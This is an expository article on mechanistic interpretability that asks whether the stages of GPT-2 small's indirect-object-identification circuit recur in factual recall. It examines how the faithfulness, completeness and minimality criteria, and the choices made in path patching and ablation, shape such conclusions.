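# Judging whether the stages of the indirect-object circuit recur in factual recall: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

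## The IOI circuit, factual recall and the question of shared stages

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. They often study one narrow behaviour at a time, looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the behaviour. They test the claim by interfering with those components and measuring the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model from OpenAI, that accounts for most of the model's ability to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. The circuit performs it in three stages, in which some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the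 name that remains.

The same model can also continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". This is factual recall, in which the model produces an attribute that is stored in its weights but not stated in the prompt. Whether the stages of the IOI circuit recur in factual recall matters for how useful circuit analysis is. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* that if a model handled every task in an idiosyncratic way, a separate circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the whole model.

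### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vector begins as a code for the token and its place in the text. Each layer then adds something to it, so that at any depth the vector is a running sum of everything earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At one position, one layer of GPT-2 small computes

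x_new = x_old + (h_0 + h_1 + … + h_11) + m

where the h terms are the outputs of twelve attention heads and m is the output of an MLP. The model has twelve such layers and so 144 heads. A label such as 10.0, or L10H0, means layer 10, head 0, counting from zero.

An attention head carries information between positions. It computes a query at the receiving position and a key at that position and every earlier one. Positions whose keys match the query better get a larger share of attention, and the shares add up to one. The head then takes a value from each position, weights it by the share, and adds the result to the residual stream at the receiving position. Queries and keys (together, the QK matrix) determine where a head attends, while values and the output step (the OV matrix) determine what it adds. Either can change without the other. In the IOI circuit, one group of heads alters the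 queries of another group, which still copies in the same way, but from a different position.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) acts on each position separately, so it can transform the information already there but cannot fetch any from elsewhere in the sentence. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that earlier research mostly located a model's stored facts in the MLPs, but they think this view is too simple.

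After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Performance on IOI is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of "Mary" over "John". The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words that were neither name. The logit difference leaves out those words and compares only the two candidates. IOI prompts include the wrong candidate, but for a factual prompt such as "The capital of France is", the researcher has to choose one, and "Rome", "Lyon"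 and "France" would each test something different.

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output and running the rest of the model. The replacement can be zero, an average over prompts (mean ablation), or the component's output on another prompt (resample ablation). Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later layers may rely on the component's typical output. An average preserves whatever is constant across the prompts used to compute it, which can include the information the ablation is meant to remove. An average over IOI prompts would still carry the information that some name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names instead.

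Activation patching takes a component's activation from a run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on a matched prompt. If the prompts differ only in the country, and the patch lowers the logit of "Paris", the component was carrying information about the country. Wang and colleagues used a narrower version, path patching, which changes only what one component sends to chosen later components.

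### How GPT-2 small picks the name

According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. This takes more than one attention head. In very small attention-only models, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) found that a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. The head could copy names to the output but could not also determine which one to copy.

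GPT-2 small divides the labour among the following heads.

| Class | Heads | Part in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Detect, by supplying the induction heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Suppress |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Oppose the copy |
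| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy when the name movers are missing |

These add up to 26, the number in the 2022 preprint. In the abstract of the conference version, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) report 28, also in seven classes.

The circuit detects the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. In text where token A was once followed by B, they normally raise B's score when A appears again, which helps to predict repeated phrases. They can do this because previous token heads mark each token with the identity of the one before it, so an induction head at the second "John" can find the token that followed the first. In IOI, the induction heads point to the earlier "John", and Wang and colleagues say they did not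 work out how.

The S-inhibition heads act at the last token, "to". (The S stands for the subject, John.) They put about half of their attention on the second "John", pick up what the detecting heads left there, and change the queries of the name movers so that these attend less to John. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in their output, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the identity of the name. They patched in outputs from prompts where one or both signals pointed the wrong way, and found that a simple sum described the outcome well:

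logit difference ≈ 2.31 × P + 0.99 × T

P is 1 when the position signal is right and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 when the name signal is right, 0 when it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 when it is reversed. Reversing both signals changed the measured logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model then favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal. The heads therefore "suppress" John indirectly, by steering the attention of other heads, mostly by position, which lowers John's score.

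Name mover heads, which also act at the last token, complete the task. They give "Mary" an average attention of 0.59 and raise the score of whatever they attend to. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's OV matrix and measured how often the same name appeared among the top five tokens. The rate was above 95% for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

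The negative name movers attend to names much as the name movers do but lower the names' scores, which in IOI works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that this hedges against confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and described it more exactly. When earlier layers already predict a token that has appeared in the prompt, the head attends back to that token and lowers its score. In "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. They estimate that this copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's effect. It differs from S-inhibition in that it acts directly on the output scores and depends on which token the model currently predicts. An author who reports "suppression" in some other task may mean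 either operation.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. McDougall and colleagues traced part of the recovery to the negative heads, which had less to suppress once the name movers were gone. A head that looks inactive in the intact model can therefore still be able to fill a role, so any list of the heads that matter depends on which other heads the researcher has removed.

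Wang and colleagues tested the three-step algorithm by adding a sentence that repeats the other name ("Mary had a good day"). Errors rose from 0.7% to 23.4% of prompts, as expected if the model relies on detecting duplicates. But a model that discarded every repeated name would have had no name left to output, and this one still chose correctly on about three-quarters of prompts, which suggests that the algorithm is not a literal description of what the model does. The circuit also includes only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit does well on the easier of Wang and colleagues' validation tests but fails the hardest.

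The roles recur in other models with some changes. Merullo and colleagues reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, where the one active negative head attends to the second "John" and lowers that name directly, which helps the model choose the correct name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists S-inhibition heads and name movers in Pythia-160M, another small model, together with one head that lowers the wrong name and another that lowers the right one. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, *Test, then Route* (2026) found that the name movers were individually weak. The strongest restored only 0.27 of the difference between a prompt and its role-swapped counterpart. So even within IOI, models with "the same stages" can use different heads and suppress a name in different ways.

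### When the answer is not in the prompt

*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) defines factual recall as the completion of subject-relation-object associations stored in the model's weights. For example, France is the subject, "capital of" the relation, and Paris the object. In the IOI task, the answer appears in the prompt, so a head can produce it by attending to "Mary" and raising the score of "Mary". In factual recall, "Paris" does not appear in the prompt, so no head can produce it this way.

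IOI and factual recall share at least one attention head in GPT-2 small. Lv, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found that heads 9.8 and 10.0 carry the country's name to the last position, where a later MLP turns the prediction towards the capital. Head 10.0 is also one of the three name movers of IOI. On this description, it copies the answer in IOI but only part of the question in recall. Yao and colleagues prefer to describe a comparable head in GPT-2 medium as extracting an attribute, because on "The official language of France is" its output already contains the answer, while "France" has almost no probability at the last position. A "mover" may therefore move the answer, the subject, or information about the subject that earlier layers have computed, and the IOI movers do only the first. *Characterizing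 Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) even treats copying and recall as competitors, testing whether individual heads favour a capital given in the prompt or the one the model has memorized.

At first sight, the other two stages fit no better. "The capital of France is" contains no repeated name and no second candidate, so it is unclear what a detecting head would detect or what a suppressing head would suppress. A prompt can be built to supply both, such as "France and Italy signed a treaty. The capital of France is", but here the repeated country is the one the model needs. Applied literally, the IOI rule would discard France and lead to Rome instead of Paris.

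### Three claims about transfer

"The same circuit is at work" can mean at least three things, and they license different predictions.

The least demanding claim is component reuse, which means that the same heads or MLPs matter in both tasks. Given component reuse, a researcher can predict that ablating head 10.0 will disturb the recall of capitals as well as IOI, but cannot tell what the head does in either task. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) raise the same point about new prompt formats within a single task, where a model that still succeeds may be using the same components, the same components differently, or different components.

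Role reuse is the claim that components in both tasks do the same job, whether or not they are the same components. It supports predictions about experiments nobody has run yet. If recall has a mover head in the IOI sense, the head's OV matrix should copy its input tokens, the amount it raises a token's logit should grow with its attention to that token, and changing its query should change which token's logit it raises. A head whose OV matrix turned "France" into "Paris" would fail the first of these tests, even if it were important to recall.

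Stage transfer is the stronger claim that the same roles occur in the same order and act on one another in the same way. If it holds, disturbing the detecting heads should change the output of the suppressing heads, then the movers' queries, and then the answer. Holding the movers' queries fixed should remove most of the disturbance's effect on the answer. Recall should also have a counterpart to the extra sentence about Mary, a small addition to the prompt that misleads the detecting heads and produces a predictable error.

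Each claim predicts more than the one before, though role reuse does not strictly imply component reuse, since two tasks could share every role without sharing a single head. A large overlap in heads does not guarantee shared stages either. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI in GPT-2 medium with a task in which the model names the colour of an object described in the prompt, and found 25 of the 32 most important heads in common. The middle stage, however, was different. The heads that do the suppressing in IOI did not usefully help with colours. Other heads instead marked the object in question, which directed the mover heads towards the right colour.

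No one appears to have claimed that factual recall proceeds by detecting, suppressing and copying. Lv and colleagues describe three different steps, in which heads pass along the subject, an MLP amplifies or erases the contributions of individual heads, and a deeper MLP applies something like a function from countries to capitals. They do report suppression in the final layer, but it lowers the correct answer. The closest thing to a suppression stage is in Yan and Jia's *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studies questions with several answers, such as the cities of a country. The model promotes all the answers and then suppresses those it has already given, whereas in IOI the suppression comes before the copying and determines what the movers copy.

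The idea that the IOI stages recur in factual recall is thus a hypothesis by analogy, and researchers have to define what each stage would do in recall before they can test it. For example, some heads might pick out the subject and the relation, others might suppress competing answers such as Lyon, and others might move the capital to the last position. Researchers choose these definitions, and loose ones will fit almost any mechanism that selects and moves information. The definitions therefore need to specify in advance the signal each stage passes on and the intervention that should disrupt it.

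## What faithfulness, completeness and minimality measure

Wang and colleagues validated the IOI circuit with three scores, and most later circuit studies use some version of them. All three depend on the model's mean logit difference over many IOI prompts. F(M) is this mean for the whole, unmodified model M, and it is 3.56 for GPT-2 small. F(C) is the mean for a candidate circuit C. To measure it, researchers replace the output of every head outside C with an average, so that only the heads in C can respond to the particular names in the prompt.

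### Three scores and a redundant model

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The smaller the gap, the more faithful the circuit.

Completeness repeats the comparison after removing the same heads from both. If K is a set of heads in the circuit, and C \ K means the circuit without them, the incompleteness score is

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

and a complete circuit keeps this score small for every possible K.

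Minimality concerns single heads. A head v belongs in the circuit if there is some K, not including v, for which removing v as well makes a noticeable difference:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The reason for removing K first is easiest to see in a model where two chains of heads do the same job. Wang and colleagues use such a case to motivate their definitions; the numbers here are invented. Suppose head a1 feeds a2, head b1 feeds b2, and either chain alone produces a logit difference of 4. Both chains together still produce 4, and with neither chain the difference is 0. A fifth head, d, does nothing.

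| Candidate circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness score | Minimality score of its weakest head, with the best K |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| a1, a2, b1 | 0 | 4 | 0 (b1) |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a1, a2, b1, b2, d | 0 | 0 | 0 (d) |

Every candidate is perfectly faithful, but only the circuit with exactly the two chains is a correct account of the model. The circuit of a1 and a2 is incomplete because removing a1 reduces its score to 0, while the model still scores 4 through the other chain. In the four-head circuit, removing a1 alone does not change the score, so testing only with K empty would wrongly suggest that a1 is unnecessary. With K = {b1}, so that b1 is already removed, removing a1 reduces the score from 4 to 0.

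Completeness needs more evidence than minimality. To show that a head belongs in the circuit, as minimality requires, researchers need only one suitable subset K. Completeness must hold for every K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so in practice researchers can search for a counterexample but cannot rule one out.

The example also shows why a search for the smallest faithful circuit can go wrong. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2026 paper on circuit discovery with provable guarantees, distinguishes several meanings of minimality. The strongest requires the smallest valid circuit overall. If "valid" means faithful, the smallest circuit in the example is either a1 and a2 or b1 and b2, and both fail the completeness test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "circuit non-uniqueness" for cases like this, where two different circuits are both faithful on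 the same task. A researcher who found the a chain in one task and the b chain in another could conclude that the tasks use different circuits, even though the model has both chains available in each task.

### How the IOI circuit scored

The IOI circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues compared it with a naive circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes. The naive circuit has a gap of 0.1, probably partly because it omits the negative name movers, which work against the correct answer. If faithfulness were the only criterion, the naive circuit would be better, with half as many heads.

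It also omits the backup name movers, which take over the copying when the name movers are ablated. These heads led Wang and colleagues to look beyond faithfulness. They kept eight of them, using a cutoff they call arbitrary, 2% of the effect on the logit difference. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the repeated name, and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. They guessed that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, but did not test this.

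Faithfulness doesn't show that the naive circuit is missing the backup name movers, because these heads contribute little while the name movers are working. The completeness test does, by removing the same set of heads, K, from both the model and the circuit. When K is the three name movers, the model performs almost as well as before, but the naive circuit has no heads left to copy the name.

Backups also distort the ranking of heads in the circuit. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how much the logit difference falls when a group of heads takes the values it would have on an alternative prompt. On this measure the backups looked more important than the name movers, at 0.74 against 0.14, because the backups compensate when the name movers are patched. When they also held heads further downstream at their original values to prevent compensation,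 the order reversed, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. They compare this to a standard puzzle about causation, in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. The bottle breaks with or without Suzy's throw, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no effect of her throw.

Wang and colleagues tested completeness on random subsets of the circuit, on whole classes such as the S-inhibition heads, and on sets built greedily. Each step of the greedy search drew a few heads at random and added the one whose removal had the largest effect. The full circuit did well on the random subsets and the whole classes, where the naive circuit clearly failed. On the greedy sets, the full circuit's incompleteness scores reached up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference, and the naive circuit did about as badly. One of these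 sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the greedy sets, so they could not say what the circuit lacks.

The tests on whole classes matter most for the question of shared stages, because a stage is roughly one class of heads or a few classes. The greedy result limits what one can infer from these tests. The circuit and the model respond alike when one class is missing, but they may not when half of one stage and half of another are missing.

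Each head in the circuit passed the minimality test, because for some choice of K, removing it changed the circuit's score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. That threshold is low, and the scores vary widely. Removing the negative head 10.7, after the other negative head, raised the circuit's score from 3.13 to 4.07. Removing the backup head 9.0, after many other heads, lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41. Both heads pass, but an account of IOI could leave out 9.0 and lose almost nothing.

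### Later definitions under the same names

Recent papers often keep the names of the criteria but change the formulas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines completeness as the performance that remains when the circuit is ablated, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and the model with everything ablated scores 0. A perfect circuit scores 0. Apart from the rescaling, this is the original test, run only for the case where K is the whole circuit.

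The two definitions of completeness can give different results for the same circuit. In the invented model, the circuit of a1, a2 and b1 is perfectly faithful, and removing all three heads reduces the model's score to 0, since b2 is useless without b1. The circuit is therefore complete under the later definition. Under the original definition it is far from complete, because removing a1 alone reduces the circuit's score to 0 but leaves the model's at 4. The later test shows that the model cannot do the task without the circuit, but not that the circuit contains every component the model would use if others failed.

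*Query Circuits* (2025) calls the same kind of test a test of necessity, and ordinary faithfulness the test of sufficiency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as synonyms. It reports minimality as the fraction of the model's connections that the circuit keeps, which measures the circuit's size and not whether each part contributes. A report that a circuit for factual recall is "faithful, complete and minimal" could mean that it passed the three original tests, or that it is small, sufficient and necessary.

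### Scoring a circuit on a second task

Wang and colleagues defined the criteria for one circuit on one task. Applying them to factual recall requires a common scale, because a gap of 0.46 may be small on one task and large on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a normalised version of faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

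Here m is the mean logit difference on the task, and m(∅) is its value when every component takes the activation it has on a counterfactual prompt. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit outperforms the model, and it can fall below 0.

Suppose the model has a logit difference of 6 on questions about capitals, and the empty circuit has 1. If the IOI circuit reaches 3 on the same questions, its normalised faithfulness is (3 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.4. This looks poor, but a circuit found on the capital questions themselves might reach only 5, or 0.8. Dividing by the target task's own score allows for this:

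transfer score = f(IOI circuit on recall) / f(recall circuit on recall) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5

Rai and colleagues instead subtract the scores, which gives a shortfall of 0.4, and count a transfer as failed only if the shortfall exceeds an estimate of the noise. Subtraction is safer when the target task's own circuit is weak, because scores of 0.1 and 0.2 also give a ratio of 0.5, although they differ by only 0.1 and neither circuit explains much.

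Either figure needs a comparison with random circuits of the same size. If 26 random heads also reach 0.4, the IOI circuit has no special connection with recall. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections.

Before computing these measures, a researcher must decide what it means to run the IOI circuit on a factual prompt. Wang and colleagues defined the circuit's nodes as heads at particular token positions, such as a duplicate token head at the second "John". "The capital of France is" has no repeated name, so the researcher must either choose an equivalent position or keep each head at every position, which makes the circuit larger than the original.

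The MLPs are a harder problem, because the IOI circuit contains none and Wang and colleagues left them all running when they scored it. If the MLPs also run during the recall test, much of the machinery that looks up facts stays in place whichever heads the circuit contains. If the researcher ablates them, the circuit will probably fail at recall because it lacks MLPs, and that failure would not be evidence about the stages carried out by heads. One reasonable solution is to leave the MLPs running in the circuit, the empty baseline and the model, so that the score measures only what the heads add. The replacement values for the heads also need a new reference set, and the choice of set alone can change the result considerably.

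Completeness is the most useful of the three criteria for judging stages, provided that K, the set of heads removed, is a whole stage. In IOI, removing all four S-inhibition heads reduces the circuit's score to 0.24, and removing the three duplicate token heads reduces it to 0.60. A researcher could remove the same heads on recall prompts, once from the IOI circuit and once from the full model, and compare the results.

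| Circuit's recall score | Model's recall score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls equally | Recall depends on these heads, and nothing outside the circuit replaces them |
| Falls | Unchanged | The model has other components that can compensate |
| Unchanged | Falls | The model uses these heads through routes the circuit lacks |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | These heads play no visible part in recall |

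The incompleteness score is close to zero in both the top and bottom rows, because in each the circuit and the model respond in the same way. A low score is therefore evidence of a shared stage only if removing the stage also harms performance. Researchers need to report both values of F as well as their difference.

### What each criterion can support

The three criteria are best suited to testing component reuse. A high transfer score shows that the IOI heads are sufficient for much of recall, given whatever else was left running. Recall may not use all of them, though, because a few heads that carry the country's name to the last position might account for the entire score. Measuring minimality on the recall prompts can settle this. If head 10.0 scores highly and the S-inhibition heads score zero for every K tried, the tasks share that head but not the circuit.

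Testing necessity by removing a circuit adds a different kind of evidence, but it cannot by itself show whether two tasks share components or the removal damaged the model generally. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore compute a score called "net". They divide the harm that removing a circuit does to its own task by the harm from patching all the candidate heads, then subtract the average harm to other tasks. If removing the IOI circuit harms recall, this counts against the claim that the circuit is specific to IOI. The same harm is expected if recall uses the same heads, but it would also occur if every task needed those heads. Showing that IOI and recall share heads therefore also requires a third, unrelated task that the same ablation leaves mostly unharmed.

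Stage transfer also concerns how the stages depend on one another, and removing them in combination gives some evidence about that. If two stages act in series, removing either should do about as much harm as removing both. If they are redundant, removing one does little harm but removing both does a lot. If they contribute independently, the losses roughly add up. Finding the series pattern in IOI but the additive pattern in recall would be evidence against stage transfer. Finding the series pattern in both tasks would be consistent with stage transfer, but it would not show which stage comes first or what passes between them.

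The scores are least informative about role reuse. The IOI circuit could score 0 on recall even if other heads detect, suppress and copy in the same way during that task. A low transfer score is therefore evidence against component reuse but doesn't settle whether roles are reused. Even with a high score, the same heads could be doing a different job.

### A circuit for in-context learning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies the criteria to a task that is closer to recall than IOI in one respect, because the model has to match the query by its meaning. The prompt contains up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label for its class, such as "foo" or "bar", and the model has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao found the same general mechanism in three models of three to four billion parameters. Some heads write the class of each sentence into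 its label token. "Readers" later match the class of the new sentence against these classes and collect the right label, and "brakes" lower the score of the label seen most recently.

The faithfulness test in Qwen3-4B kept 79 of the model's 1,152 heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of each remaining head with that head's output on another prompt with the same pair of labels. It made these replacements only at the final position and left the rest of the prompt to run normally, so it covers how the model reads the stored labels, not how it stores them.

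Gao and Gao measure performance by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one, in nats (one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in the odds). The intact margin was 0.55 on one set of labels, which they call symbols, and 1.14 on another made of rare words. Keeping only the 79 heads lowered it by 0.28 and 0.47, respectively. Gao and Gao summarise this as keeping about 60% of the margin, but the exact figure depends on the formula. As a plain fraction of the intact margin, the circuit keeps 49% on symbols and 59% on rare words. Normalised against the result with no heads kept, the figures are 59% and 51%, which reverses the order of the two label sets. A random set of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads, so the 79 heads clearly matter. But when Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text as the replacement, the named heads did no better than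 random ones.

A later version of the circuit, with 189 heads, exceeds the intact model by 0.89 nats on symbols and 1.26 on rare words. This is an improvement if the aim is to show that the circuit is sufficient. But the circuit is less faithful by the original definition, because the absolute gap between circuit and model was previously 0.28 on symbols and 0.47 on rare words. The circuit overshoots because many of the late heads it leaves out oppose the answer. Wang and colleagues kept such heads in their circuit because a complete account should include them if the model uses them on the task, and the same reasoning applies here. Common summary scores treat overshooting differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that overshooting improves CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve as the circuit grows, but worsens CMD, which measures the distance from a score of 1.

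Gao and Gao call the larger circuit complete because, in the layers where they place the mechanism, removing the leftover heads no longer lowers the margin. They also show that groups of heads chosen on one set of prompts have the same effect on new prompts. Removing twenty readers, for instance, lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads barely changed it. But the original completeness test compares the circuit with the model after removing the same heads from each. Neither experiment does this, so the circuit has not passed that test.

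On minimality, Gao and Gao acknowledge that their account departs from a sparse circuit. The largest loss from removing any single head was 0.14 nats. They explain this by output strength: no head adds more than 0.2 nats directly, so a 1.3-nat answer needs at least seven heads. This cannot be the whole explanation, because when they removed seventeen of the twenty main readers and multiplied the output of the remaining three by four, the margin recovered only partly. The missing readers must have supplied something besides strength. Gao and Gao also did not run the conditional test, in which a head counts if it matters once others are removed, so their result shows that the mechanism is spread over many heads but not that any of those heads would fail the minimality criterion.

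The study includes a small transfer test. When the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", the heads identified up to that point kept only about a quarter of the part of Qwen's margin that follows the examples in the prompt. Gao and Gao then searched for more heads on these prompts and added 110, after which the circuit kept nearly all of it. They conclude that the same stage uses more heads when the labels are words. That may well be right, but a circuit enlarged on the second task is no longer evidence that the first circuit transfers to it. The part of the margin that comes from the meaning of the words, which the model must have stored in its weights, lay largely outside the circuit. Removing the MLPs that the circuit does not include lowered the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels, against 1.1 with symbols. If factual recall is similar, a circuit that moves information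 around the prompt could transfer perfectly and still not explain how the model retrieves the fact.

### Why the scores do not test the roles

All three criteria are calculated from F, which depends on which heads are in the circuit, not on the stages assigned to them. Swapping the names "induction head" and "S-inhibition head" throughout the account of IOI would therefore not change the score of any given set. The names influence only which sets a researcher thinks of removing.

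The minimality scores for IOI depend little on the roles assigned to the heads. After removing name movers 9.9 and 10.0, Wang and colleagues removed the third, 9.6, and the logit difference rose from 1.91 to 2.11. Removing a head that copies the right answer should have lowered it. Head 9.6 still passes because the formula uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. The backup name movers also pass, including the two that favour or lower the repeated name, contrary to their label. The case for the main roles rests on Wang and colleagues' separate evidence, such as attention patterns and copying tests.

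A single faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran a standard circuit-finding method on a mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the circuits found for each task separately. Neither of those separate circuits worked on the other task, and most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of them. If a circuit found on a mixture of IOI and recall prompts does well on both, the most likely explanation may be that it contains a circuit for each.

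Showing that a head is necessary does not establish its role either. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied a head in another Qwen model that helps with adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring its activation repaired most of the damage from ablating its group of heads. But moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. The answer to the addition problem gained no more than it did in a control where both prompts required the same operation.

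The in-context learning circuit offers the most direct comparison, because Gao and Gao scored it in several models and then tested the connections between its stages. In Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the named heads alone match or exceed the intact model on arbitrary labels, so the faithfulness results don't show that the stages differ between the two models. Gao and Gao then changed what the readers write while holding the inputs of later layers fixed. In Qwen this removed nearly two-thirds of the readers' effect, so most of that effect reaches the output through later heads and MLPs. In Llama it removed none of the effect, so the readers appear to act on the output directly.

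## How patching and ablation choices shape the result

Wang and colleagues found the stages of the IOI circuit with path patching, which measures how much one component affects another along the direct route between them. They paired each IOI prompt with a copy containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". To test the route from a sending head to a receiver, such as the query of a later head, they ran the model four times:

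1. Run the prompt with unrelated names and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output taken from run 1 and every other head held at its output from run 2. The MLPs respond normally. Record the value the receiver would have had.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to that recorded value, and let everything after it respond normally.

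The route's effect is the average change in logit difference from the unmodified model to run 4, over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Holding the other heads fixed in run 3 blocks any influence that would reach the receiver through a third head.

### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues first used the final vector at the last position as the receiver. Patching the routes from three heads, which they called name movers, lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching the routes from two others, the negative name movers, raised it. They next used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. They then found duplicate token and induction heads by using the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver, and the previous token heads by using the induction heads' keys.

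This procedure returns an ordered chain of groups for almost any task, because each round searches only among heads earlier than the last group found. Finding such a chain in factual recall would therefore be weak evidence that the stages of the indirect-object circuit recur there. *The Same But Different*, a 2024 comparison of models trained in different languages, notes that path patching alone only identifies important heads.

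The search also depends on whether the researcher traces a head's queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' values, because the copying tests had already shown what these heads write. They also left out the keys, since "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. Both omissions are risky when studying factual recall. By the time a head reads from "France", earlier layers may have added information about Paris at that position, and the head's values would carry it. A researcher who traced only the queries, as in IOI, could find the heads that direct attention but miss the retrieval of the fact.

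Path patching in this first form tests one sender at a time. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths, so that a researcher can test a whole hypothesis and measure how much of the behaviour it explains. They tested the standard account of induction in a two-layer model, in which a previous token head supplies the keys of an induction head. The account was correct but incomplete, explaining only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. They then added more paths, partly by inspecting where the hypothesis failed, and the expanded account explained 73.5%.

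### What the counterfactual varies

Patching a component that has the same output on both prompts changes nothing, however much the model depends on that component. Patching from a counterfactual prompt therefore reveals only the computation whose input differs between the two prompts.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small usually completes with another number. They suspected that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to 82.5%, and doing the same to head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. When they instead patched in the heads' outputs from a prompt with a different number, the probability stayed at about 88%, because both prompts contained a number and the patch left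 the relevant signal in place. Patching every head in this way also left the probability at 88.1%.

Wang and colleagues used the same principle to find where the position signal in IOI comes from. They patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences in which the first "John" was in a different position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that fall. From the second experiment alone, they would have concluded that the duplicate token and induction heads hardly matter.

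Later work on IOI often swaps names instead of introducing new ones. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which gives another valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer. They then restored each head's original output, one head at a time, and recorded which heads had an unusually large effect on the logit difference. This detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, which form the circuit's middle stage, but only one of the three name movers, which form the last. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" instead, with the same model and task, made the last stage prominent, and almost every method they tried found all three name movers.

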